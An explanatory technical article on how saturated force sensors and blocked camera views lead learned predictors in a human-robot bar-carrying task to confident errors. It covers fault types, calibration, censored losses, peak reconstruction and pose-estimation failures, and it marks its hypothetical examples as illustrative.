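# How sensor faults lead learned predictors to confident errors: saturated force sensors, blocked cameras and the defences tried

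## Sensors, learned predictors and out-of-distribution inputs

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as force, temperature or light, into a stream of numbers. Many robots, vehicles and monitoring systems pass those numbers to a learned predictor, a model trained on recorded data to map sensor readings to an estimate, a forecast or an action. A sequence model is a learned predictor that takes a series of readings over time. It may be a recurrent network, which processes the readings one step at a time and carries a memory forward, or a transformer, which compares all the steps with one another.

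A learned predictor works only while its sensor readings relate to the world as they did in the training data. A sensor fault is any condition that breaks this relation, such as a force sensor reaching the end of its range, somebody walking between a camera and the person it tracks, or a cable working loose. The predictor has no other access to the world, so it processes faulty readings the same way as good ones and may return a wrong answer with high stated confidence.

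Engineers call an input out of distribution when it is very unlikely given the training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) argues that roboticists should judge such inputs by how they affect the competence of the whole robot as well as that of a single model.

### A robot that forecasts a push

Two people carrying a table coordinate largely by pushing and pulling on it. In *Improving Human-Robot Interaction Effectiveness in Human-Robot Collaborative Object Transportation using Force Prediction*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu had a robot and a person each hold one end of a light aluminium bar and carry it 6 to 8 metres past walls and columns. A model forecasts the force the person will exert over the next second.

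Ten times a second the system records five inputs:

- a map of nearby obstacles from the robot's laser scanner, 100 by 100 cells, each 10 cm wide;
- an "environment force", a computed quantity that pulls the robot towards the goal and away from obstacles;
- the person's force, from a sensor on the robot's wrist;
- the robot's forward and turning speed;
- the distance and direction to the goal.

The model takes the last two seconds of these inputs, twenty samples, and returns ten future force values, each with two horizontal components. Software feeds this forecast to the controller that normally converts forces into wheel speeds, adds up the speeds to estimate the path the person wants, and shifts the planner's next waypoints towards that path. Errors in the forecast therefore cause errors in the robot's movement. In a trial with 18 volunteers, the average rating of trust in the robot rose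 from 4.11 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale when the forecast was on. The rating of its aggressiveness also rose, from 3.06 to 4.11, which Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu attribute to the robot reacting earlier.

Speed is easier to forecast than force, but it follows force with a lag and smooths out its small variations, as Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu explain in *Exploring Transformers and Visual Transformers for Force Prediction*, so a person's change of mind shows up in the force first. Forecasting force, however, relies heavily on one wrist sensor. A newer model, which Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu present in *Force and Velocity Prediction in Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation Tasks*, puts 93.7% of test forecasts within tolerance at one second (an error under 1.2 newtons, N, in size and under 18 degrees in direction). With the person's past force hidden from the model, the figure falls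 to 80.9%. The drop gives a rough idea of how much the forecast depends on that sensor, although hiding an input is a different test from falsifying it.

Suppose that the same robot also has a camera, and that a pose estimator, a program that locates body landmarks called keypoints (a wrist, a knee), supplies the person's posture to the predictor. This extended robot and the numbers given for it from here on are hypothetical, but its components are real. Solak, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *Context-aware collaborative pushing of heavy objects using skeleton-based intention prediction*, inferred from posture how a person meant to move a heavy object that carried no force sensor. *Transformer-Based Prediction of Human Motions and Contact Forces for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes a network that forecasts contact forces from body movements recorded by a motion-capture suit. For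 a robot that pulls a sleeve onto a person's arm, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, combined recent force readings with a three-dimensional view of the arm. Because the sleeve hides the arm from the camera, they recorded the arm beforehand and assumed that the person keeps still. That assumption does not hold for someone walking backwards with one end of a bar.

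### Training and stated confidence

The input window is the stretch of recent readings that a sequence model receives at each step. In the carrying robot, it holds twenty samples and moves forward by one sample every tenth of a second. A single bad reading therefore stays in the window for two seconds and is part of the input to twenty successive forecasts.

To make training examples, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu cut their recordings into three-second pieces. The first two seconds of each piece are the input *x*, and the last second holds the right answer *y*. This gave 12,239 pieces, of which 90% went into training. Training then adjusts the internal numbers of the model *f* until its average error over the examples is small. A common measure, which Sun and colleagues used for their force model, is the mean squared error:

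L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, trained a transformer to forecast the motion of a carried object, with a variant whose loss penalizes large errors less steeply. Both losses are summed only over recorded windows, so training does not directly constrain the model's output for a window that never occurred in the recordings.

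The carrying model returns bare force values, with no indication of how far to trust them. Other predictors state a confidence, and they do so in one of two forms. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, attaches a probability to each: "push forward" 0.90, "hold" 0.08, "pull back" 0.02. A predictor of a continuous quantity can return a mean μ and a variance σ², say 5 N with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 N, which amounts to odds of roughly 95% that the true force lies between 4 and 6 N. Designers usually train this kind of output by minimising the average of

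½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term always penalizes a wide range, and the second penalizes a narrow range when the forecast misses. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted spread matches the errors in the training data.

*DTRT* (Liu, Tong and Zhang, 2025) presents a transformer for shared manipulation that takes past motion and human force and returns a weighted mixture of bell curves over future paths. The robot follows the most probable path. A separate weight, rather than the forecast's spread, sets how firmly it acts. This weight is κ = 1/(1 + e^(−α‖f‖)), where *f* is the measured human force and α is a constant. It is one half at zero force and approaches 1, which gives the person full priority, as the force grows. A faulty force reading would therefore affect the robot's behaviour through both the forecast and the weight.

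### Types of sensor fault

Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the output when nothing is wrong with the system being measured. If the bar jams against a door frame and the wrist sensor shows 40 N, the sensor is working properly. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is the difference between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. A loose gauge would be a fault, a wrong force reading would be an error, and a robot steering into a column would be a failure.

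By that standard, fog in front of a working camera is not a camera fault. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, nevertheless follow common practice and use "fault" for outside conditions as well, because these also corrupt the output. The wider usage suits learned predictors, which receive the sensor's output but not the cause of any corruption in it. It also covers occlusion, in which an object, a person or dirt on the lens blocks a camera's view.

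Balaban and colleagues sort faults by behaviour into bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults such as a stuck value. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) add outliers and saturation, and write each type as a formula with an adjustable severity. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) add timing errors and missing data. Below, *x* is the true force, *r* is the reading, and the numbers are illustrative.

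| Fault | Reading | Example on the carrying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | r = x + b | The sensor shows 3 N with nobody touching the bar |
| Drift | r = x + b(t) | The zero point creeps up by 2 N over an hour as the sensor warms |
| Scaling | r = a·x | A half-detached gauge turns every 10 N push into 7 N |
| Noise | r = x + random value | A steady 5 N push comes out as 3.8, 6.1, 4.4 |
| Spikes | r = x, with rare large jumps | One sample of 30 N appears between neighbours of 5 N |
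| Saturation | r = x, cut off at ±L | A sensor with a 50 N limit shows 50 N for an 80 N shove |
| Stuck value | r = c | The reading stays at 4.1 N whatever the person does |
| Missing data | no reading | A cable cuts out for half a second and the software fills in zeros |
| Delay | r(t) = x(t − d) | Each reading arrives 0.3 s late under the current time stamp |

Several of these faults have mundane causes. Many force sensors rely on strain gauges, thin metal grids whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. According to Balaban and colleagues, a gap in the glue under a gauge produces a bias or a scaling error, a temperature difference between the loaded gauge and its reference produces a bias, and a poor contact at the lead wires produces an intermittent or complete loss of signal. Intermittent faults are the hardest to track. The meaning of "noise" also varies between papers. Balaban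 and colleagues use it for a signal that has vanished, leaving only random values, while Brandt and colleagues add random values to a signal that is still there.

A healthy 50 N sensor could produce every reading in the table. Simple remedies are less useful against such in-range faults, whose readings lie within the sensor's normal values. Yang and Mavrogiannis, for example, smooth their robot's wrist readings and ignore very small forces, which deals with jitter and a slight offset. A reading stuck at 4.1 N, or one that is 30% too low, would pass through such a filter unless it fell below the cut-off. The effect on predictions can be large. Every type of model that Brandt and colleagues tested did worse than always guessing the training average under at least one fault setting.

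### What a fault does to p(x) and p(y | x)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) gives the usual names for two kinds. In covariate shift, how often each input occurs, written p(x), changes, while the probability of each output given an input, written p(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes and p(x) stays the same.

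The carrying model divides forces by 12 N, the largest force that Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu considered, so that its inputs fall between −1 and 1. A sensor stuck at 50 N gives an input of about 4.2. The training density p(x) is practically zero there, and the forecast is whatever the model's fitted formula gives so far from any example. The same would happen if an unusually strong colleague really did shove the bar with 50 N, since the model has examples of neither case.

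Suppose that in the training recordings a steady reading of 5 N was usually followed by a force of about 5 N. If the sensor then develops a bias of 3 N, it reads 5 N when the person is pushing with 2 N. The right forecast is now about 2 N, but the predictor still returns 5 N. The bias has changed p(y | x), and inspecting that one reading would not reveal the fault because 5 N is an ordinary value.

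Most real faults change both the distribution of inputs and their relation to the output to some degree. If the force channel gains a constant bias *b* and nothing else changes, the new input distribution is p(x − b) and the new relation is p(y | x − b), so both shift by *b*. With a 3 N bias, the shift would be visible over ten minutes of readings, though any single window might look normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a software example, a module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A value of 20 is mild in Celsius but well below freezing in Fahrenheit, and the usual range of values also differs between the two scales.

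Common values can also form a rare input. The stuck sensor in the table gives twenty readings of exactly 4.1 N over two seconds. Each reading is ordinary, but no human hand holds a force that steady for that long, so the window as a whole is out of distribution. A force reading of zero while the body leans hard into the bar is also out of distribution.

Researchers who measure the harm from faults usually corrupt the input *x* and leave the target *y* unchanged. Windmann and colleagues do this so that any rise in error must come from the injected fault. The design suits recorded data, but it omits the response of a person in contact with the robot. When a false forecast moves the bar the wrong way, the person pushes back, which changes *y* too.

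### Calibration and confident errors

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model assigns to its predictions and how often, or how closely, they are right. When a well-calibrated classifier gives its answers a probability of 0.9, nine in ten of them are right. If a model predicts a mean and a variance, the true value should fall inside its 95% range 95% of the time. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy, since a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but of little use. It still matters in robotics because the controller has to decide how firmly to follow a forecast. In *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, a review of robots that work in physical contact with people, Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025) write that the controller must receive calibrated uncertainty along with the estimate of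 a person's intent.

"Nine times in ten" is an average over some population of cases. Designers usually check calibration on held-out windows from the same sort of recordings as the training data. If p(x) or p(y | x) changes, the average is over different cases, which the earlier check doesn't cover. Accuracy also depends on the population, even without a sensor fault. The original carrying model put 92.3% of its one-second forecasts within tolerance on test data, but only 89.1% with 18 new volunteers on the hardest of the five courses. The test figure was also inflated because the test windows came from the same people as the training windows and neighbouring windows shared half their samples.

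A sensor fault can have a far worse effect than that. With the same 3 N bias, a predictor might give 5 N with a standard deviation of 0.5 N. That error range may be right when the sensor is working properly, but here the true force is 2 N, six standard deviations away. A normal distribution gives a miss at least that large a probability of about two in a billion. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction to which the model assigns high probability or a narrow error range. A controller that follows narrow forecasts more firmly would let this one control the bar almost entirely.

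## What a saturated force sensor reports

The carrying robot's force sensor can saturate, or reach the end of its range, even when nothing is broken, for example if the person stumbles and grabs the bar or the bar hits a door frame. The robot's own movement adds to the load. According to ATI Industrial Automation's *F/T Transducer Six-Axis Force/Torque Sensor System Installation and Operation Manual* (2026), which covers the company's standard wrist sensors, the forces during hard acceleration or braking can be many times the static ones.

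### From load to number

Most wrist force sensors produce a reading in the same sequence of steps:

1. The load bends small metal beams inside the sensor.
2. Strain gauges glued to the beams stretch with them.
3. A circuit turns the change in each gauge's resistance into a small voltage, and an amplifier enlarges it.
4. A converter rounds the voltage to a whole number. A 16-bit converter can output 65,536 different numbers.
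5. Software multiplies the gauge values by a calibration matrix, a table of constants that the maker measures for each sensor, and obtains forces in newtons and torques in newton-metres (N m).
6. Software may then subtract an offset and filter out fast variations.

The signal can clip at several of these steps. An amplifier cannot produce a voltage above its supply, a converter has a maximum reading, and a programmer may add a limit to the result. Siemens explains in a support article that an overloaded sensor clips the signal before it is digitised, even when the recording equipment has unused range. A program that checks only for the converter's maximum reading would miss this clipping.

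Later processing can hide saturation. ATI Industrial Automation's *RS422 Axia Manual* (2022), for a family of wrist sensors, describes a bias function that stores the present load, such as the weight of a gripper, and subtracts it from every later reading. If an operator zeroes a 50 N sensor while it carries 5 N, its readings saturate at 45 N in one direction and 55 N in the other, so a rule that looks for readings of 50 N misses the saturation.

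Saturation is harder to spot after averaging. Suppose the sensor takes 1,000 samples a second and software averages every hundred into one reading for the forecasting model. In one interval, the person pushes with 80 N for 40 samples and 30 N for the other 60, so the true average is 50 N. The sensor's limit is 50 N, so it records the 80 N samples as 50 N and the average comes out as 38 N. This reading is 12 N too low, but it looks ordinary because it is well below the limit.

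A sensor with a much larger range would avoid most of this, but makers usually state accuracy as a share of the range. An error of 1% is 0.5 N on a 50 N sensor and 5 N on a 500 N one. A sensor can also survive loads far beyond its measuring range. ATI Industrial Automation sells its small Nano17 Titanium with sideways ranges of 8, 16 or 32 N, and the body survives a sideways load of 160 N. Sideways loads between the chosen range and 160 N leave the sensor undamaged but make its readings useless.

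### One saturated gauge, six wrong outputs

A six-axis sensor measures three forces and three torques, and its gauges share the work. Software computes the outputs together:

F = C g

The sensor's six outputs are *F* = *Cg*, where *g* is the list of gauge values and *C* is the calibration matrix. If gauge *j* clips and falls short by an amount *e*, output *i* is wrong by Cᵢⱼ · e. The error affects every output that depends on that gauge.

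A simplified example is a sensor with two gauges that each clip at 60 units. One gauge responds to the force plus the torque, the other to the force minus the torque. Software recovers the force as half their sum and the torque as half their difference. A load with a force of 50 and a torque of 20 should give gauge values of 70 and 30. The first gauge clips at 60, even though the force and torque are each below 60, so the software computes a force of 45 and a torque of 15. Both outputs are wrong, and neither is at a limit.

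Because the force and torque axes share gauges, ATI Industrial Automation warns that all force and torque readings are invalid when any gauge saturates or stops working, and that a combined load can saturate the sensor even when each component is below its rating. Sharing gauges also gives a larger range and finer resolution. In an example from the Axia manual, the sideways force is about 346 N on a sensor rated for 1,000 N, and the twisting torque is 45.5 N m out of 50. These are 35% and 91% of the two ranges, which add up to more than 100%, so the sensor counts as out of range.

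On the carrying robot, torque is more likely than force to saturate the sensor. If the robot grips the bar rigidly, a person who pushes sideways with 30 N one metre from the wrist applies a torque of 30 N m to the sensor. Even a modest push may therefore use up most of the torque range.

### Status flags

The Axia sensor outputs a 32-bit status code that flags errors. Bit 27 turns on when a gauge goes out of range, and bit 30 when the computed forces or torques do. Bit 2 signals a broken gauge. An open electrical connection drives the gauge's value to its positive maximum, much as an overload would. Bit 31 turns on with any error.

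These flags are easy to miss for two reasons. The sensor's query command returns only the six forces and torques by default, so the user has to request the status code. The three range and gauge flags also clear automatically 32 samples after the problem ends, which takes from 4 milliseconds at the fastest sampling rate to 66 at the slowest. The carrying robot reads its sensors every 100 milliseconds, so a program that checks the flags only at those readings can miss an overload that starts and ends between them. The program has to record any flag raised between readings and keep it until the next one. The carrying model does not take a saturation flag as an input, so a separate check would have to stop a bad reading before it reached the model.

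A force sensor can also lose accuracy before its output saturates. ATI Industrial Automation's *Axia80-M8 Complex Loading Detail* describes a zone just past the calibrated range of one Axia model where the sensor still outputs data, but less accurately. At higher loads, the output may stop increasing with load.

### Hard clipping and gradual flattening

The simplest model of saturation is hard clipping. For a true force *x* and a limit *L*, the reading is

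r = max(−L, min(x, L)).

Tactile pads, the soft sensing skins on some robot fingertips, behave differently. Many of them contain a camera that watches the pad deform. For a ball pressed into a thick elastic pad, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics*, give the standard relation between the force F and the indentation δ:

F = (4/3) E* √R δ^(3/2),

where E* is the effective stiffness of the materials and R is the radius of the ball. The indentation therefore grows as F^(2/3), so eight times the force gives only four times the indentation. At that higher load an extra newton moves the pad half as far, and if the camera measures movement with the same precision, the error in the force doubles. Real pads depart from the formula when they are thin, have a rigid backing or deform strongly. A thin pad that a hard push has already squeezed against its backing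 can hardly move any further.

A convenient formula for gradual flattening is

r = L · tanh(x / L),

which follows the true force closely when it is small and levels off towards L. It is only an illustration, since each pad has its own curve.

### A push that rises from 30 to 80 N

Suppose the person's push rises steadily from 30 N to 80 N in half a second and falls back just as fast. The sensor can read up to 50 N, and for simplicity it measures only this force.

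| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True push (N) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Reading, hard clipping (N) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Reading, gradual flattening (N) | 26.9 | 33.2 | 38.1 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 33.2 | 26.9 |

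With hard clipping, the measured peak is 30 N too low. From 0.2 to 0.8 seconds the reading is constant, which looks like a steady push, while the true force rises and then falls at 100 N per second. The reading doesn't show that the person starts to ease off at 0.5 seconds. The total push over the second, the force multiplied by time, comes out at 46 N s instead of 55 N s.

A working force sensor's readings might vary by 0.3 N from sample to sample even under a constant load, but a saturated sensor can return exactly the same number each time. Identical readings at the limit are therefore a good but not certain sign of saturation. A saturated sensor's readings can still vary if noise enters after the clip, for example in the converter. Readings can also repeat without saturation, because the Axia sends the same sample several times when the user requests data faster than the sensor samples.

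An overload can also leave an error behind. In a Siemens example, two accelerometers record the same shock, and the more sensitive one saturates, gives too low a peak and then has an offset that decays slowly. Force sensors can have hysteresis, an error left by earlier loads. If the 80 N push left the force sensor reading 2 N low, it would read 38 N instead of 40 N at 0.9 seconds. By then the flag would probably have cleared, and the offset would be an ordinary in-range bias.

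Gradual flattening loses less information. Each force still has its own reading, so software can recover the push x from the reading r with x = L · arctanh(r / L), where L is the limit the reading approaches. But errors in the reading have a larger effect as the push grows. For a 30 N push, a 0.5 N error in the reading becomes a 0.7 N error in the recovered push, and for an 80 N push it becomes 3.3 N.

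Tactile systems often learn this conversion from data. *Robust Learning of Tactile Force Estimation through Robot Interaction* (2018) presents a neural network that converts the signals of 19 electrodes in a robot fingertip into a force, with a median error of 0.06 N in size and 3.5 degrees in direction. The robot used these estimates to lift objects, and an estimate below the true force could lead it to crush a soft one. When a sensor measures a single force, saturation always makes the reading too low. A controller that presses until a 50 N sensor shows 60 N will keep pressing harder until something else stops it.

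### Clipped readings as censored data

A reading at the limit still carries some information, namely that the true force is at least 50 N. Statisticians call such data censored. The ordinary loss for a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, ½ log σ² + (r − μ)² / (2σ²), treats the reading *r* as exact. For a clipped reading, the censored loss uses the probability that the force is at or above the limit:

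−log [1 − Φ((L − μ) / σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. Readings below the limit keep the ordinary loss. The two treat a reading of 50 N very differently when σ is 5 N:

| Forecast mean | Ordinary loss ("exactly 50 N") | Censored loss ("at least 50 N") |
|---|---|---|
| 40 N | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 N | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 60 N | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| 80 N | 19.6 | 0.00 |

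If a person pushes with 80 N and the sensor clips the reading at 50 N, the ordinary loss heavily penalizes the correct forecast. Training with this loss pulls the forecasts for all hard pushes down to 50 N. It also makes them overconfident, because clipped targets are all identical. Where earlier readings make clipping predictable, the loss keeps falling as the forecast settles on 50 N and its σ shrinks towards zero.

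The censored loss is practically zero for a forecast of 80 N and also for one of 500 N, so other examples have to keep the forecast realistic. It works only if the recordings mark which samples clipped. With a six-axis sensor, a clipped reading is a lower bound for the saturated gauge but not necessarily for the computed forces, as the two-gauge example suggests, so the loss should apply to the gauge values, which the Axia can output on request. The loss also corrects only the target. The carrying model takes the same force channel as an input, so a designer would have to add a second channel that marks clipped samples.

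A simpler method is to discard clipped readings altogether. White, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Optimal Experimental Design Accounting for Sensor Failure*, took this approach to decide where to put accelerometers on a structure with three tiers on a base, which they call the wedding cake. The aim was to work out the forces at the base from the measured vibrations. A computer model offered 267 possible sensor positions and directions. White and colleagues simulated 100 random runs of the forces and treated an accelerometer as lost in any run where its predicted reading exceeded 500 g, that is, 500 times the acceleration of gravity. They then chose the layout *w* that minimised

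(1/100) Σⱼ log det C(Rⱼ w),

where Rⱼ removes the sensors that clip in run *j* and C is the covariance, or joint uncertainty, of the estimated forces. Some positions on the top tier clipped in more than 80% of the runs. The conventional method ignores clipping, and the new layout differs from its layout by avoiding the top plate. Across the failures they examined, layouts that allowed for lost sensors did better on average.

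All of this was simulated. Treating a clipped sensor as lost discards the information that the acceleration was at least 500 g, but it is a safe choice when clipping distorts the whole signal, as it does in a six-axis force sensor. The example also shows why designers run into saturation so often, since they are tempted to measure where movement is greatest.

### Clipping on purpose

Programmers also clip readings deliberately before a model uses them, as the designers of one peg-insertion robot did with its force inputs. Clipping makes sense because a 50 N reading lies far outside the carrying model's training data. If software caps the scaled value at 1, which stands for 12 N, the network never has to extrapolate along that channel.

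The cut also removes the evidence of the fault. Pushes of 12, 50 and 80 N all become exactly 1, and the push in the table above, from 30 N up to 80 N and back, becomes a flat line. Forces of 12 N occur in the training data, so a single value of 1 would not be unusual for the model or for any detector that receives the same inputs. Checks for saturation therefore need the raw readings from before the cut.

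In *FeelAnyForce*, Shahidzadeh, Caddeo and colleagues (2024) took a milder approach with a camera-based tactile pad. They trained a network on more than 200,000 presses to estimate forces of up to 15 N, with an average error of about 4% on objects not in the training data. During training the network also reconstructs a depth image of the pad. They scaled these images to a range slightly wider than that of the training set, so that unfamiliar contacts would not saturate. This preserves the difference between a strong contact and an extreme one, as long as both fall within the wider range.

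### Rebuilding the missing peak

Some researchers try to restore the signal lost to clipping. *MoE-Gyro* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for gyroscopes, which measure how fast something rotates. Cheap gyroscopes have the same problem as force sensors, because the low-noise ones have a small range.

Their system cuts the signal into segments. If a segment contains three clipped samples in a row, the software sends it to a reconstruction network, and it sends quiet stretches to a separate network that removes noise. Only the clipped samples are replaced by reconstructed ones. The reconstruction network is a masked autoencoder, meaning that training hides parts of a recording and the network learns to fill them in. Three additions adapt it to clipped peaks:

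- In the attention step, where the network weighs samples against one another, a term −d² / (2s²) reduces the influence of samples that are *d* steps apart. The network learns the width *s*, so nearby samples count most.
- The loss compares the slopes between neighbouring samples and the heights at turning points, because an ordinary squared error tends to flatten peaks.
- A further penalty discourages signals with implausibly high or low energy, given how the tiny moving mass inside the sensor behaves.

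Pan and colleagues recorded rotations with an iPhone 14 at 100 samples a second, clipped them in software at 450 degrees per second and compared the reconstruction with the original. Their method reduced the mean squared error at the peaks to 0.325 of what clipping alone caused. HEROS-GAN, a network that needs matched pairs of clipped and unclipped recordings for training, reduced it to 0.354, and a polynomial method in Matlab reduced it to 0.515. Pan and colleagues describe this as extending the range from ±450 to ±1,500 degrees per second.

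A squared error of 0.325 means the typical error is still 57% of the original, because the square root of 0.325 is 0.57. The illustrated example is much better than this average. The method reconstructed a true peak of −1,731.8 degrees per second as −1,453.7, which recovers 78% of the missing part. If the average held for the 80 N push, where clipping removes 30 N, the reconstructed peak would typically be wrong by about 17 N.

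The method would probably not work as well on a robot's force sensor. The reconstruction uses samples from both sides of a peak, but a live forecast has only the rising side. Half a second into the example, the sensor has returned 30 N, 40 N and then 50 N four times, and a push that levelled off at 55 N would have given the same readings. A rotating phone also has inertia, so its speed cannot jump, whereas the force at a hard contact can change within milliseconds. A person's push through a bar is probably smoother, but the energy penalty for a gyroscope's moving mass has no obvious equivalent for a human arm. In a six-axis sensor, the reconstruction would also have to work on the gauge values, before the calibration matrix spreads the error across the axes.

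The rebuilt value is a single number with no error range. A predictor would receive it as a measurement and might make overconfident forecasts from it. Reconstruction looks more useful for repairing old recordings before training, when the whole peak is available and a person can compare the result with other sensors.

### Tests on forecasting models

There is only indirect evidence of how much clipped inputs harm a forecast. In *Evaluating Time Series Models for Urban Wastewater Management*, Singh, Ling and colleagues (2025) used the previous 72 hours of data to predict how full an overflow basin in Duisburg, Germany, would be over the next 12 hours. They trained six types of network 100 times each on three years of hourly readings from 35 sensor channels. They then corrupted one input channel at a time with outliers, missing values or clipping, at error rates from 10% to 50%. Clipping replaced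 the lowest and highest readings with the channel's 20th and 80th percentiles.

Error increased least for the TCN, which passes filters over the series, followed by the TFT, which combines attention with recurrent layers, and N-HiTS, which forecasts the whole period at once. The LSTM and DeepAR were the most sensitive. Both are recurrent networks that forecast one step at a time, so an early mistake can feed into later steps.

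These results pool all three kinds of error, so they do not show the effect of clipping alone. Clipping also changes fewer readings than the stated rate, because only about 40% of readings lie outside the two percentile limits. A rate of 50% therefore alters roughly 20% of all readings. A real sensor would instead saturate at rare peaks, usually at one end of its range. Peaks matter most in a sewer, and Singh and colleagues scored them separately, but on uncorrupted data.

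On MuViS-C, a benchmark for models that estimate one quantity from other sensors' readings, clipping was on average the mildest of the faults tested. This is plausible because clipping leaves every reading below the limit intact, and an average over all readings gives little weight to the few moments when the sensor saturates. For the carrying robot, those moments include the stumble and the collision, when a good forecast matters most.

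There appear to be no direct tests of how saturated force sensors affect learned predictors. Studies of tactile pads measure accuracy within the range of the training data, and research on clipping uses gyroscopes, sewer sensors or simulated accelerometers. An experiment could mount a 50 N sensor in line with a much larger one, so that both carry the same load, and have people push past 50 N. The small sensor would supply the clipped input and the large one the true force, and the difference between the forecasts made from each would be the effect of saturation. Shahidzadeh and colleagues already stack sensors in this way, with their tactile pad on top of an ATI Axia80 that supplies the reference force.

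## What a camera-based system reports when its view is blocked

A saturated force sensor still gives a lower bound on the push, but a camera with a blocked view gives a complete image that shows the obstacle where the person should be, and nothing in the file marks the hidden parts as missing. In joint carrying, the load can cover the partner's hips, the partner's own body can cover an arm during a turn, and passers-by can walk between the carriers. The extended carrying robot must estimate a posture from each of these images, and the software that does this usually returns a full set of body positions even when part of the body is hidden.

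### From image to pose

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *3D Human Pose Estimation using Spatio-Temporal Networks with Explicit Occlusion Training*, built a typical pose estimator, which works in stages:

1. A detector finds and tracks the person, and software crops the image around them and resizes the crop to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. A network estimates where each keypoint lies in the crop.
3. A lifting network turns the two-dimensional positions from a series of frames into a three-dimensional pose.

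Most systems also attach a confidence score to each keypoint, and many smooth the result over time.

The second stage often produces a heatmap for each keypoint, a grid of numbers that are high where the wrist, say, probably is. As Gu, Chen and Yao (2023), in *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation*, explain, the network learns to reproduce a smooth bump of fixed width, centred on the position in the training labels. Software then reads two values off the grid H:

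position = argmax H, confidence = max H.

Every grid has a highest value, so this rule returns a position even when the wrist is nowhere in the crop. Regression methods return coordinates directly, without a grid. Some also return a spread σ and use 1 − σ as the confidence, while others give every keypoint a confidence of 1. YOLO-Pose models, which are fast and widely used, find all the people in an image and their keypoints in a single pass. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) says that these models' confidence score rates the person as a whole, so it does not show which keypoint is doubtful.

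The lifting stage must recover depth, which a single image lacks. A point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears in the image at u = c + fX/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the image centre. Many pairs of X and Z give the same u, so the lifting network relies on what it learned about body proportions and movement. A robot with a depth camera can measure Z at the keypoint's pixel instead, but then an obstacle corrupts the position in another way. Suppose f is 600 pixels and the wrist appears 150 pixels right of the centre at a depth of 2 metres, which puts it 0.5 metres to the side. If somebody's arm crosses that pixel at a depth of 1 metre, the software places the wrist 0.25 metres to the side and a metre too close.

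A common way to smooth the result is to mix each new position with the previous output:

output(t) = a · position(t) + (1 − a) · output(t − 1),

where a lies between 0 and 1. A small a removes more jitter but also makes an error last longer.

### A hidden wrist, sample by sample

Suppose the partner's wrist moves steadily to the side and the load hides it from the third sample on. The table gives illustrative outputs, with the score for the last three samples.

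| Output | Wrist position in five samples (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | – |
| Low score, with zeros filled in | 0.40, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Plausible invented position | 0.40, 0.45, 0.46, 0.45, 0.46 | 0.8 |
| Another person's wrist | 0.40, 0.45, 1.05, 1.06, 1.08 | 0.9 |
| Stale value | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.9 |

A low score is the most useful of these outputs. *CIGPose* (2026) shows this with an ankle that is occluded and in shadow. The network's output for the ankle is spread out with a low peak, while its output for the visible nose has a sharp, high peak. The score helps only if the next program uses it. A predictor that takes only positions receives the location of the low peak, which can wander from frame to frame. Replacing doubtful positions with zeros creates a different error, because zero is also a valid coordinate, and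 the predictor may receive a body with an impossibly long arm.

When a joint is hidden, the pose estimator infers a plausible position for it from the rest of the body. *Human Pose Estimation for Real-World Crowded Scenarios* (2019) compares an ordinary network with two that learned to label keypoints as visible or occluded. Those two learned the distinction but were no more accurate, which suggests that the ordinary network already infers hidden joints from visible ones. The guess is often good, but it is likely to be worst when the person does something unusual, such as pulling back with an arm that usually pushes. That is also when the force forecast depends most on posture. The predictor then receives an ordinary posture with an ordinary score, so the error is as hard to detect as a force sensor fault that produces readings within the normal range.

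When the estimator switches to another person's wrist, the score may be high because there really is a wrist at that position. In the table, the wrist moves 0.60 metres in a tenth of a second, or 6 metres per second, which a simple speed limit would catch. Smoothing can hide the jump from a later check. With a = 0.3, a jump of 0.60 metres comes out as steps of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.09 metres, which looks more like a quick reach. The estimator can also confuse the left and right limbs of the same person. Cheng and colleagues prepare their lifting network for this by randomly swapping left and right keypoints during training.

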